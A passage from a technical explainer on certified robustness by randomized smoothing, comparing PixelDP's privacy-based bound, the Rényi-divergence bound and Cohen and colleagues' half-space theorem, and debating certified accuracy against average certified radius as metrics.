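        for k = 1 to 1000:
            ε = top · k / 1000
            room = p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B
            if room > 0:
                L = σ·ε / (Δ · √(2 · ln(1.25 · (1 + e^ε) / room)))
                best = max(best, L)
        return best
```

A coarse grid cannot produce a false certificate, because each ε on the grid gives a valid size. If the grid misses the best ε, the certified size is smaller than it could be. With only the five values of ε in the table above, the program would still return 0.36σ and 0.56σ.

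Some noise rules, including Balle and Wang's exact one, can't be solved for L. Bisection works for these, because the sizes that pass form an unbroken interval:

```
function L_max_by_bisection(passes):
    low = 0
    high = any size that fails
    repeat 30 times:
        middle = (low + high) / 2
        if passes(middle): low = middle
        else:              high = middle
    return low
```

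The function passes(L) checks whether any permitted pair of ε and δ satisfies the robustness condition at L. We can find a starting value for high by doubling a guess until it fails. Thirty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a billion. The program returns low, the last size known to pass, so any remaining error makes the certified size slightly too small.

Both programs need only the two scores. Running the network on the noisy copies takes most of the computation, but once we have the scores, we can change the noise rule or refine the search without running the network again.

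### A public implementation

AIJack, an open-source Python library of attacks and defences for machine-learning models, includes a version of PixelDP. It works from cautious estimates of the scores, a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. Its Laplace function returns

L · ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε)

where L and ε are the values used to build the network. This is the closed formula again, since b = ΔL/ε and the sensitivity cancels. The code also stores the Laplace scale in a variable called sigma, as PixelDP's definition of L_max does.

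For Gaussian noise, AIJack steps through δ instead of ε, from 0.001 to 0.299 in steps of 0.001. For each δ, it uses bisection to look for the largest ε, up to 1, that satisfies the condition. It then converts each passing (ε, δ) pair into a size and keeps the largest size. In principle, this gives the same answer as a grid over ε.

The published code gives smaller sizes because it does not reset the search interval for ε when it moves to the next δ. In both of our examples, the first δ is so small that every ε up to 1 passes, so the bisection ends with a narrow interval just below 1. The search for every later δ is then confined to that interval. In the running example, the code therefore never reaches the best pair, at ε ≈ 0.90, and returns about 0.34σ instead of 0.36σ.

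The confident input loses more certified size. Its best ε is 1, so the narrow interval is in the right place, but each new δ halves it. By δ = 0.045, the interval is smaller than the precision of the computer's arithmetic, so the code stops testing. It returns about 0.39σ, whereas continuing to δ = 0.256 would have given 0.56σ.

The sizes are still valid, because the code accepts only pairs that satisfy the condition. But a user would see the confident input's certified size shrink by almost a third and might blame the method. Resetting the interval to run from 0 to 1 at the start of each pass through the loop fixes the problem.

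## What does a size tell that a yes-or-no check at a fixed threshold does not?

A fixed-threshold check takes an input x and a preset attack size T. It returns yes if it finds a proof that no perturbation of size T or less changes the label, and no otherwise. A size calculation takes only x and returns the certified size R(x). If the check returns yes at T = 0.3, we know only that R(x) is above 0.3. If it returns no, R(x) is at or below 0.3, but this doesn't mean that an attack of size 0.3 exists.

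### From a size to a check, and back

Once we have R(x), the check returns yes if R(x) > T. The inequality is strict because R(x) covers only perturbations smaller than itself. Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues also count an input when R(x) equals T, whereas *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) counts only larger sizes. The choice rarely matters in the middle of the range, but at T = 0 every prediction passes under the looser rule, even one with a certified size of zero. Ties are also common at the maximum size, because every input whose noisy copies all get the same label has that size.

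Finding a size with a yes-or-no check requires a search over radii. Cohen and colleagues did this to compare their method with an older certified defence by Wong and colleagues, whose public code takes an image and a radius and returns TRUE or FALSE. They used bisection to find the largest radius that returned TRUE for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set.

Bisection assumes that a yes at one size implies a yes at every smaller size. Robustness has this property, since the perturbations of size up to 0.2 include all those of size up to 0.1. An exact verifier always determines whether a label-changing perturbation exists, so its answers have the property too, and bisection converges to the true distance. A conservative verifier can return no even when no such perturbation exists, so it might return no at 0.1 and yes at 0.2. A time limit can have the same effect. The search may then return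 a smaller size than the verifier could have proved, but the result is still valid because it is always either a size that got a yes or zero.

Each halving of an interval takes one yes-or-no check, so narrowing it from a width of 2 to below 0.01 takes eight checks per image, or 80,000 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If every check ran to the 1,000-second limit of the 2026 verification competition, a single image would take over two hours.

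With noise, the yes-or-no check and the size use the same scores, so finding the size takes almost no extra computation. Cohen and colleagues proved that σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) is a certified size whenever the top score p_A is above one half (the next section explains why). *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) rearranges this formula to turn the check into a threshold on the score, since the size reaches T exactly when p_A reaches Φ(T/σ). For σ = 0.5 and T = 0.5, the required score is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Two images with top scores of 0.85 and 0.999 both pass, but their certified sizes are 0.52 and 1.55.

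### Three attack sizes in PixelDP

PixelDP has three attack sizes that are easy to confuse. The construction attack bound is a property of the network, L_max is a property of a single input, and the threshold T is whatever attack size someone wants to check. T can change at any time without affecting the network.

With a construction attack bound of 0.1, the running example's scores gave an L_max of about 0.092. That image passes at T = 0.05 and fails at T = 0.1, even though the designer chose the noise for attacks of size 0.1. The construction attack bound therefore does not by itself guarantee anything about a particular image.

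### Five images, two models

Suppose we test two models on the same five images and get these results:

| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct, 0.46 | correct, 0.90 |
| 2 | correct, 0.40 | correct, 0.70 |
| 3 | correct, 0.36 | correct, 0.38 |
| 4 | correct, 0.28 | correct, 0.12 |
| 5 | wrong, 0.22 | wrong, 0.16 |

The formula for certified accuracy at T is:

CA(T) = (number of inputs with the correct label and R(x) ≥ T) / (number of inputs)

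Both models have a certified accuracy of 60% at T = 0.3 and pass on the same three images, so anyone who ran only this check would call them equal. But model A leads by 80% to 60% at T = 0.2, and model B leads by 40% to zero at T = 0.5.

The certified sizes give the certified accuracy at every threshold T at once. In the drawing below, T increases from left to right, and each bar's length is the certified size of one correctly classified image. The highest bar that reaches a given T marks the certified accuracy there, so the right-hand ends of the bars trace the curve of certified accuracy against T.

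```
Model A
 80%  ##############                                  0.28
 60%  ##################                              0.36
 40%  ####################                            0.40
 20%  #######################                         0.46

Model B
 80%  ######                                          0.12
 60%  ###################                             0.38
 40%  ###################################             0.70
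 20%  #############################################   0.90

      |         |         |         |         |
 T =  0         0.2       0.4       0.6       0.8
```

The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises. A wrong prediction doesn't count, however large its certified size, and neither does an abstention, where the classifier declines to answer. This matters because, as *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out, a classifier that falls back on the most common label under noise can be very stable, and it should not score well for that alone.

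Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy under any attack smaller than T. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes accuracy under attack as difficult to compute exactly, so it estimates a certified attack size for each test image. These estimates give a lower bound on accuracy at any attack size.

The certified accuracy curves of real models also cross. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) compared their training method, MACER, with SmoothAdv, which trains on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER had higher certified accuracy at T = 0.5 (59% to 57%), but SmoothAdv had higher certified accuracy at T = 0.75 (47% to 43%). Both had fallen to zero by T = 1, because a finite number of noisy copies limits the size that can be certified. The curves of PixelDP networks with different amounts of noise cross too.

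### Acting only on certified predictions

Lecuyer and colleagues propose using the sizes to compute certified accuracy on a test set, as above. They also propose acting on a prediction only if its L_max reaches T, and passing the remaining inputs to a person. An application can set a higher T for a riskier action without running the network again.

The size is still useful when it is computed on an image that an attacker may already have changed. Call the clean image x and the received image z, and suppose they differ by less than T. If R(z) ≥ T, every image closer to z than T gets the same label as z. This includes x, so the attack has not changed the label. If the label is wrong, the clean image would have been mislabeled too.

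Lecuyer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against a network by Madry and colleagues, which was then the strongest defence without a certificate. With T = 0.05, PixelDP certified more than 60% of the inputs, and those predictions were 93.9% accurate. They do not report the attack size for that accuracy. Under ℓ2 attacks of sizes up to 1.1, the certified predictions were up to ten percentage points more accurate than the Madry network's. Raising T to 0.1 made the certified predictions more accurate but reduced their number.

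The comparison somewhat favors PixelDP, since the Madry network had to answer every input while PixelDP could skip the hard ones. The proof covers only attacks smaller than T = 0.05, and an attack of size 1.1 is 22 times that size, so PixelDP's advantage against larger attacks is an experimental result for one kind of attack.

The five images show the same trade-off. At T = 0.2, model A certifies all five predictions, including the wrong one. At T = 0.3, it certifies three, all of them correct. Lecuyer and colleagues call the share of certified predictions that are correct "precision on certified examples", and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls it conditional certified accuracy. This share should be reported with coverage, because a model can reach 100% by certifying only one easy image.

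A size below T does not show why the margin is small. Somebody may have attacked the image, or it may just be blurry. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, lists this "paradox of detection without distinction" among the field's problems. An attacker can also target the filter. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified size can bring the top two scores so close together that their prediction procedure usually abstains. Such attacks would not change the label, but they could leave someone with a great many rejected inputs to handle.

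Sizes can also separate serious mistakes from minor ones. Mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one is much worse than the reverse. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute a size for each serious mistake by replacing the runner-up's score with the score of that specific wrong label. If that label has a score of 0.02 in the running example, the formula σ(p_A − p_B) gives 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39 for that mistake, compared with 0.35 for a change to any label. To evaluate a whole model, Xin and colleagues use a fixed threshold again and add up the penalties for all mistakes whose certified size is at or below the threshold.

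### When a fixed check is the better tool

A check at a fixed threshold T is enough if the size of the threat is known, but the right T can be hard to choose. The intrusion-detection paper reports certified accuracy at ℓ2 sizes of 0.05 and 0.15, while the attacks under study can change every feature by up to 0.05. The ℓ2 length of such an attack can reach 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the dataset, so a pass at 0.15 does not cover all of them. If the certified size is known for every input, correcting T only requires comparing those sizes with the new value.

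A check can also take much less computation. With an ordinary verifier, it avoids the repeated runs that bisection needs, and with noise-based methods, it can require fewer noisy copies for inputs far from the threshold. The savings could be large, since *RRISE* puts the time to compute sizes for 50,000 ImageNet images by the 2019 procedure at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

Training is another place for a fixed target. Cohen and colleagues suggested training the base classifier to maximise certified accuracy at one chosen size. But a yes-or-no result is a poor training signal, because a small change to the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged. MACER uses the size instead. For each correctly classified image, it adds a penalty proportional to

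max(target − R(x), 0)

The penalty is small for an image just short of the target, large for one far below it, and zero for one above it. The cut-off also keeps training stable, since the slope of Φ⁻¹ becomes very large for scores near 0 or 1. In the main experiments, however, the target was 4σ. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, no reported size can exceed about 3.8σ, so training effectively aimed for the largest possible size.

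### The case for averaging the sizes

When two curves cross, neither model is better at every T. Zhai and colleagues therefore also compared models by their average certified radius, the mean certified size over the test set, with wrong predictions counted as zero ("radius" is the literature's usual word for the size). For the five images, the averages are:

- Model A: (0.46 + 0.40 + 0.36 + 0.28 + 0) / 5 = 0.30
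- Model B: (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.38 + 0.12 + 0) / 5 = 0.42

The average equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve. Each bar in the drawing has a height of one fifth and a length of R(x), so the bars' total area is the sum of the sizes divided by five. The average is a natural summary because it uses the whole curve and requires no choice of T. It was 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv, the two models whose curves crossed between 0.5 and 0.75.

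### The case against

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using this metric. Their first example is a classifier that returns the same label for every image. All noisy copies of an image get that label, so when it is correct, only the number of copies limits the certified size. With enough copies, the average certified size can be as large as we like.

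That growth is very slow. With ten equally common labels, σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the constant classifier certifies a radius of about 3.8 on the tenth of images it labels correctly, which averages to 0.38 over all images. Standard training on noisy images reached an average of 0.534 on CIFAR-10 at the same σ, and the constant classifier would need roughly 150 million copies of each image to match it. The theorem shows a flaw in the metric, but it does not imply that useless classifiers score best in published comparisons.

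With two labels the problem appears much sooner. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier, which is wrong on half of a balanced dataset, with one that gives the correct label a score of 0.9 on every image:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Score of 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead for good.

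Their more practical objection concerns easy images, whose top score is already close to 1. Φ⁻¹ is steep there, so raising a score from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified size from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. On a hard image, the same gain requires raising the correct label's score from zero to 0.76. An image whose correct label scores below one half contributes nothing, so a slight improvement on it goes unrewarded.

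To test whether this bias explains the field's progress, Sun and colleagues built a training method that exploits it. Partway through training, they discard the images on which the model does badly under noise. They then show it the easy images more often, and choose noise that is especially likely to fool it. This gave the highest average of the seven methods they compared on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it recovered between 85% and 97% of the best competing method's gain over standard noise training. The CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5 show what the average conceals:

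| | Standard noise training | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at T = 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| at T = 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| at T = 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| at T = 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| at T = 1.5 | 9.4% | 29.0% |
| Average certified radius | 0.562 | 0.760 |

The new method has the better average, but its error rate without an attack is almost 10 percentage points higher. A user who mainly worries about small attacks should therefore prefer the other method. For attacks of size 1, the new method is far better, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large sizes.

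Two details weaken the criticism slightly. First, at σ = 0.25, discarding hard images alone left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.2% compared with 81.3%, and raised certified accuracy at every larger size in the table. At σ = 1, it lowered ordinary accuracy by almost five points. Second, the comparison between MACER and standard noise training depends on the baseline. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues reported ordinary accuracy of 81% for MACER and 75% for standard noise training. Sun and colleagues, who trained their baseline on four noisy copies of each image, reported 78.7% for MACER and 81.3% for the baseline.

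The literature survey may be the strongest part of their case. Of ten papers that customised the base model and claimed a new best result, seven based the claim on the average alone and did not have better certified accuracy at every size.

### What to report instead

For a given failure probability and number of noisy copies, Sun and colleagues recommend first choosing an attack size, then reporting the best certified accuracy that any noise scale σ achieves at that size. Repeating this at several sizes gives a curve that does not depend on one choice of σ.

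When the number of copies may vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with many copies. Others can then work out the certified accuracy for their own number of copies without running the model. In one example with σ = 1, certifying an attack size of 0.5 with 100 copies and a failure probability of 1% requires a p_A of at least 0.81. Sun and colleagues' model gives the correct label a score that high on 31.6% of the images, so that is its expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies, the certified accuracy was 36.5%.

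For one noise scale, this distribution is the certified-accuracy curve with a different horizontal axis, since each T corresponds to the score Φ(T/σ). It therefore has the same problem that the average was meant to solve. Sun and colleagues count one model as better than another only if it is ahead at every score from 0.5 to 1, and many of the pairs they examined have no winner. Their own model has the highest average at σ = 0.5 but is the worst of the seven for scores below 0.75.

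The average certified radius is still used. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) reports it divided by σ to account for different noise scales. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* picks the noise level for each method that maximises the area under the certified-accuracy curve, which equals this average. That paper uses ACR to mean certified accuracy at a single size, though elsewhere it stands for average certified radius.

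## Can the same noise and scores prove a larger size?

With σ, p_A and p_B fixed, a better proof certifies a larger size for every image, which raises the whole certified-accuracy curve without retraining. For the running example, PixelDP's proof certifies 0.36σ, and later proofs certify 0.91σ and then 1.06σ. A matching counterexample shows that no proof can certify more than 1.06σ from these two scores alone.

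### How far apart are the two output distributions?

PixelDP limits how much the probability of any set of outputs can change between x and x + v. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used a single measure of the distance between the two output distributions instead. Let P be the list of label probabilities at x, and Q the list at x + v. Their Rényi divergence of order ρ, for any ρ above 1 (the paper writes α), is

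D(Q‖P) = 1/(ρ − 1) · ln Σ qᵢ^ρ / pᵢ^(ρ−1)

The divergence is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The proof compares an upper limit on the divergence with a lower limit.

Two Gaussian noise distributions whose centres are ‖v‖ apart have a divergence of ρ‖v‖²/2σ². Running the base classifier on the noisy copies can't increase this divergence, so the same value is an upper limit on the divergence between the two sets of label probabilities.

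The lower limit comes from the scores. Li and colleagues looked for the list Q closest to P in which label A no longer leads. In the closest one, the leader and the runner-up tie, and all the other scores grow by a common factor. Write

M = ((p_A^(1−ρ) + p_B^(1−ρ)) / 2)^(1/(1−ρ))

which is a kind of average of the two top scores that leans towards the smaller one. Any Q with a different leader then has a divergence of at least −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M). If the noise keeps the divergence below that value, the label can't change. Solving for ‖v‖ gives

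L = the supremum over ρ > 1 of σ · √(−(2/ρ) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M))

In the running example, the best order is about 1.36. M is then 0.234, and the closest tie gives 0.41 to each of the two leading labels and 0.18 in total to the other eight. The divergence of this tie from the original scores is 0.566, so L = √(2 × 0.566 / 1.36) · σ ≈ 0.91σ, or 0.46 with σ = 0.5. A coarse search over orders is enough, as it is for ε in PixelDP, because an order of 2 still gives 0.89σ.

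It is safer to take this bound from Li and colleagues' paper, because an appendix in which Cohen and colleagues restate it gives the outer exponent as 1 − ρ instead of 1/(1 − ρ). The printed formula would give about 1.36σ for the running example, which is more than any valid proof can support. Cohen and colleagues' plot shows the bound below their own, so they presumably computed it from the correct version.

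Li and colleagues also reported higher certified accuracy than PixelDP on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. Some of that gain comes from how they trained the base classifier. They penalised it for producing different outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image, and found that this alone raised certified accuracy considerably.

### The worst possible base classifier

The privacy proof and the Rényi proof use only a summary of the difference between the two clouds. Cohen and colleagues instead asked which base classifier, out of all those that give label A a score of p_A at x, gives it the lowest score at x + v.

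Compare the two clouds at some point z. The density of the cloud around x + v, divided by the density of the cloud around x, is

exp((vᵀ(z − x) − ‖v‖²/2) / σ²)

where vᵀ(z − x) is the dot product of the two vectors. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v, and it grows steadily in that direction. A base classifier that wants to lose as much of label A's score as possible (to speak loosely) should therefore return A where the ratio is lowest. That region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to v, which geometers call a half-space.

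No other region with probability p_A at x has a lower probability at x + v than the half-space. Changing the half-space into another such region means removing some points on the near side of the boundary and adding points on the far side with the same total probability at x. If the density ratio at the boundary is t, every removed point has a ratio of at most t and every added point has a ratio of at least t, so the total probability at x + v can't fall. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933 as a result about the best way to test a statistical hypothesis.

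The rest is bookkeeping. The half-space has probability p_A at x if its boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x in the direction of v. Moving the centre of the cloud to x + v brings it ‖v‖/σ standard deviations closer to that boundary, so label A's score there is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ)

A rival gains the most if it occupies the half-space at the far end. By the same argument, its score at x + v is at most

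Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ)

For the running example, these two limits are:

| Attack size | ‖v‖/σ | Label A's lowest score | A rival's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.739 | 0.140 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.595 | 0.248 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.398 | 0.428 |

The label is safe as long as the third column stays above the fourth. Since Φ is increasing, we can drop it from both sides and compare Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ with Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ. The two are equal at the certified size

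R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This is Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1, which uses the third form of the score margin, the gap between normal quantiles. In the running example the gap is 2.12, so R = 1.06σ, or 0.53 with σ = 0.5. If the noise enters after a layer with sensitivity Δ, we divide R by Δ.

The shorter formula σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) comes from replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and using the identity Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A). The result is positive whenever p_A is above one half. With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A, so both formulas give the same size. In the running example, the shorter formula gives 0.42 instead of 0.53, about a fifth less, because it uses 0.2 for the runner-up's score instead of the actual 0.1.

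We can check R against the true distance when the base classifier has two labels and a flat boundary at distance d from x. More than half of the cloud always lies on the same side of the boundary as its centre, so the smoothed classifier agrees with the base classifier everywhere, and its true distance is also d. The top score is Φ(d/σ), so R = σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d for any noise scale σ.

### No larger size follows from two scores

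No argument that uses only σ, p_A and p_B can certify more than R (Cohen and colleagues, Theorem 2). Real networks don't have flat boundaries at right angles to the attack, but proving a larger size for them would require more information than these three values.

The proof builds a counterexample for each perturbation v longer than R. For the running example with σ = 0.5, the base classifier looks like this along the direction of v:

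```
      label A           |  other labels  |      label B
 -------x---------------|----------------|------------------>  v
        0             0.42             0.64
```

The classifier assigns label A to everything up to 0.84σ = 0.42 beyond x, label B to everything from 1.28σ = 0.64 onwards, and the other eight labels to the strip in between. The two half-spaces can't overlap because p_A and p_B add up to at most 1. At x, this classifier has exactly the scores 0.8 and 0.1. At x + v, label A's score equals the lower limit from Theorem 1 and label B's equals the upper limit. When v is larger than R, B's score is higher than A's, so the prediction is B.

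A certificate based only on the two scores must be the same for this classifier as for a real network with the same scores. If it certified any v longer than R, it would be wrong for this classifier. Cohen and colleagues point out that this rules out certifying any region that contains the ball of radius R and at least one point outside it, not just larger balls.

The counterexample is an artificial classifier, and the true distance for a trained network can be well above R. Proving this requires more information, such as how the scores change as x moves. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is one attempt to prove a larger size, using a certified radius based on Lipschitz continuity.

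### The same formula from a limit on slope

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its value changes by at most K for each unit its input moves. If s(x) is a label's average score at x, then Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is that score converted to standard deviations. Salman and colleagues, and separately Levine and colleagues, showed in 2019 that this converted score is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1/σ, so it changes by at most ‖v‖/σ when x moves by v. Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote that their Theorem 1 follows from this.

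The proof looks at a very small step in some direction u of length 1:

1. The score changes at the rate (1/σ) · E[h(x + σz) · uᵀz], where z is standard normal noise and h is the base classifier's score for the label.
2. For a given average score s, this rate is highest if h is 1 where uᵀz is largest and 0 elsewhere. The worst case is a half-space again. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(s))/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve.
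3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at s is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(s)). Multiplying the two rates cancels φ and leaves 1/σ.

An attack of size ‖v‖ can therefore lower the leader's quantile by at most ‖v‖/σ and raise a rival's by at most the same amount. The gap between them starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) and shrinks by at most 2‖v‖/σ, so it stays positive while ‖v‖ is less than R, the same R as before. This holds for any h with values between 0 and 1, so it covers averaged scores as well as votes.

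It also shows why the scores are converted to standard deviations. The steepest possible slope of an unconverted score is 0.40/σ when the score is one half, but only 0.18/σ when it is 0.1. If we used 0.40/σ for both scores, the difference of 0.7 in the running example would certify 0.7σ/0.80 ≈ 0.88σ. Φ⁻¹ instead accounts for the steepest possible slope at every score along the way.

### Networks with a bounded slope by design

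A network can also have a limit on slope without smoothing. If it is built so that each label's raw output changes by at most K per unit of input, the difference between the top two outputs, divided by 2K, is a certified size. If the outputs are 5 and 2 and K is 1, the size is 1.5. The smoothed classifier's certificate has the same form, with a converted margin of 2.12 and K = 1/σ.

The source of K differs. In an ordinary network, the usual bound on K is the product of the layers' bounds. Ten layers with a bound of 1.5 each give K ≈ 58, and the certified size in the example drops from 1.5 to 0.026. The true slope may be far smaller, since the layers rarely all stretch an input in the same direction. Cohen and colleagues describe such bounds as very loose on expressive networks. To keep the product small, the designer has to restrict every layer, whereas noise fixes K at 1/σ for any base classifier.

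Such a network computes the size exactly from one run on the clean image, while the smoothed classifier needs thousands of noisy runs and still only estimates its scores. Cohen and colleagues compared their method with a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues had trained in this way in 2018 to read house numbers in photographs. The smoothed classifier had higher certified accuracy. Its base network was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate, and it is weak evidence about more recent designs.

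### The three proofs compared

The table applies the three noise-based proofs to the images from the earlier sections, with p_A and p_B in brackets.

| Proof | Running example (0.8, 0.1) | Confident input (0.99, 0.005) | Third image (0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (PixelDP) | 0.36σ | 0.56σ | 0.14σ |
| Rényi divergence (Li and colleagues) | 0.91σ | 2.09σ | 0.37σ |
| Worst-case half-space (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.06σ | 2.45σ | 0.42σ |

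With σ = 0.5, the running example's sizes are 0.18, 0.46 and 0.53. Most of the improvement came with the Rényi proof, which was within 15% of the best possible size on all three images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the half-space bound is tighter for ℓ2 attacks, but add that it relies on the noise being the same in every direction, while their own argument also works for Laplace noise.

Using the better proof, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an attack size of 0.5 for one of their ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.25. PixelDP's Gaussian certificate can never exceed 0.57σ, which is 0.14 at this noise scale, so it would have certified none of the images at 0.5 with the same classifier, noise and scores.

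### Where the privacy proof lost ground

In the running example, PixelDP's privacy proof reaches its limit at an attack size of L = 0.18, where it allows label A's score to fall to 0.30 and a rival's to rise to 0.30. The half-space argument shows that an attack of this size can lower A's score only to 0.68 and raise a rival's only to 0.18, so the privacy proof overestimates the damage several times over.

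The loose noise rule and the use of one pair of ε and δ for both scores caused this. We can measure the effect of each by correcting them in turn. The middle row below uses Balle and Wang's exact formula for Gaussian noise but still uses one pair.

| | Running example | Confident input | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical noise rule, one pair | 0.36σ | 0.56σ | 0.14σ |
| Exact formula, one pair | 0.92σ | 1.34σ | 0.41σ |
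| Exact formula, a pair for each score | 1.06σ | 2.45σ | 0.42σ |

Once the noise rule and the sharing of one pair are both corrected, the privacy proof certifies exactly the same size as the half-space proof. The noise rule caused most of the gap for the running example and the third image, while sharing one pair caused more of it for the confident input.

The reason is that each pair describes one half-space perfectly and all the others only roughly. The inequality P(S) ≤ e^ε · P′(S) + δ, where P and P′ are the probabilities at x and x + v, is an equality for the set where the density ratio P/P′ exceeds e^ε. With Gaussian noise that set is a half-space, and changing ε moves its boundary. Label A's worst case has its boundary at 0.84σ and the rival's at 1.28σ, on the far side of x, so they call for different values of ε. In the running example at L = 1.06σ:

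- For the leader's fall, the best pair is ε = −0.33 and δ = 0.503, and A's score stays at or above (0.8 − 0.503) / e^(−0.33) ≈ 0.413.
- For the rival's rise, the best pair is ε = 0.80 and δ = 0.191, and the rival's score stays at or below e^(0.80) × 0.1 + 0.191 ≈ 0.413.

The inequality is valid for negative ε as long as δ is large enough, even though definitions of differential privacy normally require ε ≥ 0.

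At the certified size, the two best values of ε differ by (R/σ)². The difference is 1.1 for the running example, 6.0 for the confident input and 0.18 for the third image. A single compromise value fits both scores less well as the certified size grows, which is why sharing a pair worsened the result so much for the confident input and hardly at all for the third image.

### All the pairs at once: f-differential privacy

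f-differential privacy, which Dong, Roth and Su introduced in 2019, covers all (ε, δ) pairs at once, so we don't have to choose among them. Lyu and colleagues used it to connect smoothing to PixelDP.

The definition imagines somebody who sees one noisy output and has to guess whether it came from x or from x + v. There are two ways to be wrong. A false alarm means guessing x + v when the truth is x, and a miss means guessing x when the truth is x + v. Lowering one rate raises the other. The noise satisfies f-differential privacy if every guessing rule with a false-alarm rate of t has a miss rate of at least f(t), for every v of size up to L. For Gaussian noise in the image, the function is

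f(t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − t) − L/σ)

The base classifier's own labels provide two such guessing rules:

1. Guess "x + v" whenever the label is not A. The false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. The miss rate is A's score at x + v, which is therefore at least f(1 − p_A).
2. Guess "x + v" whenever the label is some rival B. The false-alarm rate is at most p_B. The miss rate is 1 minus B's score at x + v, so that score is at most 1 − f(p_B).

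Lyu and colleagues' robustness condition follows directly:

f(1 − p_A) ≥ 1 − f(p_B)

As in PixelDP, the last step is to find the largest L for which the condition holds. With the Gaussian f, the left side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ) and the right side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + L/σ). These are the two limits from the half-space proof, so the largest L is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Lyu and colleagues state this as Corollary 2.2.

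On a graph of miss rate against false-alarm rate, each pair of ε and δ gives a straight line that the true curve can't go below. At t = 0.2 and L = 0.18, the line for PixelDP's best pair is at 0.30 and the curve is at 0.68, which are the two values given earlier for label A's lowest score. The curve is the upper edge of all the lines, so using f means using the best line at every point.

### Privacy profiles and hockey sticks

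The privacy profile gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. For two fixed distributions with densities p and q, that δ is their hockey-stick divergence, the integral of p − e^ε · q over the region where this difference is positive. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) explains that this is also the best result any guessing rule can achieve, and that the rule that achieves it picks the region where p > e^ε · q. For Gaussian noise, this region is Cohen and colleagues' half-space.

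Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, give a robustness condition in terms of the profile δ(ε):

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest score the leader can fall to. The second is 1 minus the highest score a rival can reach. Each term is maximized separately, so the two scores no longer share an ε, and both searches include negative values. For the running example at L = 0.5, the terms are 0.437 and 0.611. Their sum is 1.048, which is above 1, so the label is certified. The label is not certified at L = 0.55, where the sum is 0.970.

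Dvijotham and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2020 without using privacy, by treating certification as an optimisation over all output distributions within a given divergence of the original. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) restate Dvijotham and colleagues' theorem that two suitably chosen hockey-stick constraints are enough for the best possible certificate. This matches the two values of ε in the running example.

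### Why go back to privacy?

The newer theory does not certify a larger size for Gaussian noise on a single image, and by Theorem 2 it cannot. *Position* still describes the worst-case approach as the best performing of the three. The privacy version is useful where the worst-case region is hard to describe, especially when randomness enters in several places. Lyu and colleagues needed it for classifiers that add noise in more than one step.

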